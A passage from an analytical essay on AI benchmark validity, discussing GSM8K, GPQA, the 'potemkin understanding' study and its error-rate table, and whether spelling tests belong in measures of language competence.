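| Prepare for test items leaking into training data | Needs a hidden set of questions, since models do worse on new ones of the same kind |
| Use statistics to compare models | Repeated runs, with a measure of variation |
| Analyse the errors | No analysis |
| Explain why the test is valid | Compares itself with earlier maths tests, but does not discuss logical reasoning in general |

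They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics, but that claims about "logical reasoning" need more support. Much the same could be said of GLUE, whose tasks are much narrower than its name suggests. In *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, Reuel (2025) makes a similar complaint about GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions from three subjects. Developers cite GPQA scores as evidence of "graduate-level reasoning", but Reuel argues that the questions do not test reasoning.

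A review like this can show how often designers gave good reasons to trust their benchmarks, but not which benchmarks fail to measure what they should. A test may work well even if its designers never defined the ability it is meant to measure, and a carefully defined test may still contain unnoticed artifacts. Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) go beyond the review's findings when they write on the project's public page that "most benchmarks don't measure what matters". The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a paper at one of these conferences.

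Testing the stronger claim requires comparing scores across tests. Scores on two tests of the same ability should correlate strongly (convergent validity), and more strongly than scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both checks to 56 benchmarks.

Deborah Raji, who wrote the museum paper, also co-wrote the review *Measuring what Matters*. The two papers are consistent, because the museum paper rejects claims to generality but supports well-defined tests. The review's checklist likewise has designers state what they have left out and measure the parts of a complex ability separately.

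### Potemkin understanding

Teachers also judge students by tests that cover only a small part of a subject. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this works because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will give a wrong definition and write haikus with the same fault, so a few good questions are enough to reveal the mistake.

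To make this precise, they define an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that accepts or rejects every relevant string of text, such as a possible definition or example. The correct interpretation is *f*\*, and *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that people might have. A set of questions *S* is a "keystone" if it is a smallest set for which the following holds:

if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

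In other words, no person can answer all the keystone questions correctly and still misunderstand the concept. But a model might have an interpretation outside *F*ₕ that gives right answers on *S* and wrong ones elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. BERT's results fit this description, since a person who did as well on MNLI would almost certainly understand the simple passives in HANS.

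According to their abstract, tests made for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts in similar ways. But the definition supports a weaker condition, under which models can make mistakes that no person would make, as long as the test catches them. So the argument is a reason to write questions around the mistakes models make, as the designers of challenge sets do, rather than to give up on testing.

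Mancoridis and colleagues looked for potemkins by asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to decide whether an example fitted the concept, write an example under certain constraints, and edit one so that it did or did not fit. The table gives error rates for concepts that the model had defined correctly. For the task of deciding whether an example fitted, the paper doubles the error rate so that guessing scores 1, and the table halves those figures to show the actual share of wrong answers.

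| Model | Wrong when judging examples | Wrong when writing examples | Wrong when editing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

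In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to follow it in a poem, and then recognised that its words did not rhyme. All seven models date from early 2025 or before, so their error rates are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

The experiment's main weakness is that it has no human error rates. Many people can define a Shakespearean sonnet but would struggle to write one in iambic pentameter. Mancoridis and colleagues address this by giving examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept would not make. These examples show that some of the models' errors are unlike human ones, but not how many. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on LessWrong, also disputes the premise about people, arguing that students can memorise definitions and standard problems and pass exams without deep understanding.

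The same post praises another part of the study, which needs no comparison with people. Mancoridis and colleagues had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate query whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time and o3-mini only 1.5%, so such inconsistency was already rare in at least one model in early 2025.

In a third experiment, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded their own answers. About 31% of the grades were wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call their result a lower bound on potemkin understanding, because a grader may overlook some wrong answers. But a slip or an unclear question can also cause a wrong grade, so the result is a lower bound only if every wrong grade reflects a misunderstood concept.

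*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) objects to a broader assumption in this debate, that a system either has an ability at the human level or lacks it altogether. It considers focusing on a model's failures and dismissing its successes unjustified, because abilities vary by degree among people too. On this view, a model that defines a concept correctly and judges 72.5% of examples correctly partly understands it. Partial understanding seems a fairer description of most of these results than an empty façade, but it supports the same practical advice to test the use of a concept as well as its definition.

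### Does spelling belong to language competence?

People can speak a language fluently without being able to read or spell. If language competence means that fluency, a model that miscounts the r's in "strawberry" has failed a test of writing, not of language. Zhao and colleagues, who designed TASE, view competence more broadly and consider the lack of tests for handling characters and text structure a gap in existing language benchmarks.

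Comparing models with people who cannot read excuses some failures but not others. Someone who cannot read still knows who paid whom in a passive sentence and can hear that "These casseroles disgusts Kayla" is wrong. A model that fails at either lacks part of what every fluent speaker of standard English knows. But splitting the character 究 into its parts requires literacy, and drawing a syntax tree requires training that most educated people never get, so failing at these tasks is only weak evidence about a model's command of ordinary language.

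The comparison also has limits because language models work with text. Users ask them to proofread letters, copy part numbers, solve crosswords and shorten product descriptions to 80 characters. One wrong character can make a part number useless, and a proofreader has to be able to spell, however well they speak. For these jobs, it hardly matters whether spelling belongs to language competence in a stricter sense.

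A common defence is that a model can call a program to count letters, and Larni and colleagues recommend this for some string tasks. The same issue arose with arithmetic in GSM8K, whose designers gave their model a calculator. Bean and colleagues want the benchmark to handle the calculation, for instance by having the model write an expression that the scoring program evaluates. Otherwise a score depends partly on which tools each tester provides. Letter tasks need a similar rule. A company choosing a product should test the model with the tools its users will have, while a researcher studying what the model knows should test it without tools. Recognising the need for a tool is easy when a user asks for a letter count, but harder when an exact character limit appears halfway through a long request.

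Failures with letters can also matter because users may take fluent prose as proof of understanding. The linguist Emily Bender, another author of the museum paper, has long warned against this inference. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews her argument, including the description of a language model as a "stochastic parrot". It also discusses a thought experiment about an octopus that learns to imitate people's messages. The octopus can keep up a plausible conversation until a good answer depends on circumstances it cannot observe.

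The letters inside a token are a little like those circumstances, although models learn much about spelling indirectly. The keystone idea helps explain why the remaining errors surprise people. Someone who writes a polished paragraph can almost certainly count the letters in a short word, so a user who judges a model by the same standard will trust its count too. Neither Bender's argument nor the thought experiment shows how often users make this mistake.

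Bowman and Dahl's first criterion is that a benchmark should cover the language-related behaviour its task requires. A test of proofreading must therefore include spelling, while a test of sorting film reviews can leave it out. The criterion doesn't clearly settle what a test of "general language understanding" should include, because that phrase does not name a task.
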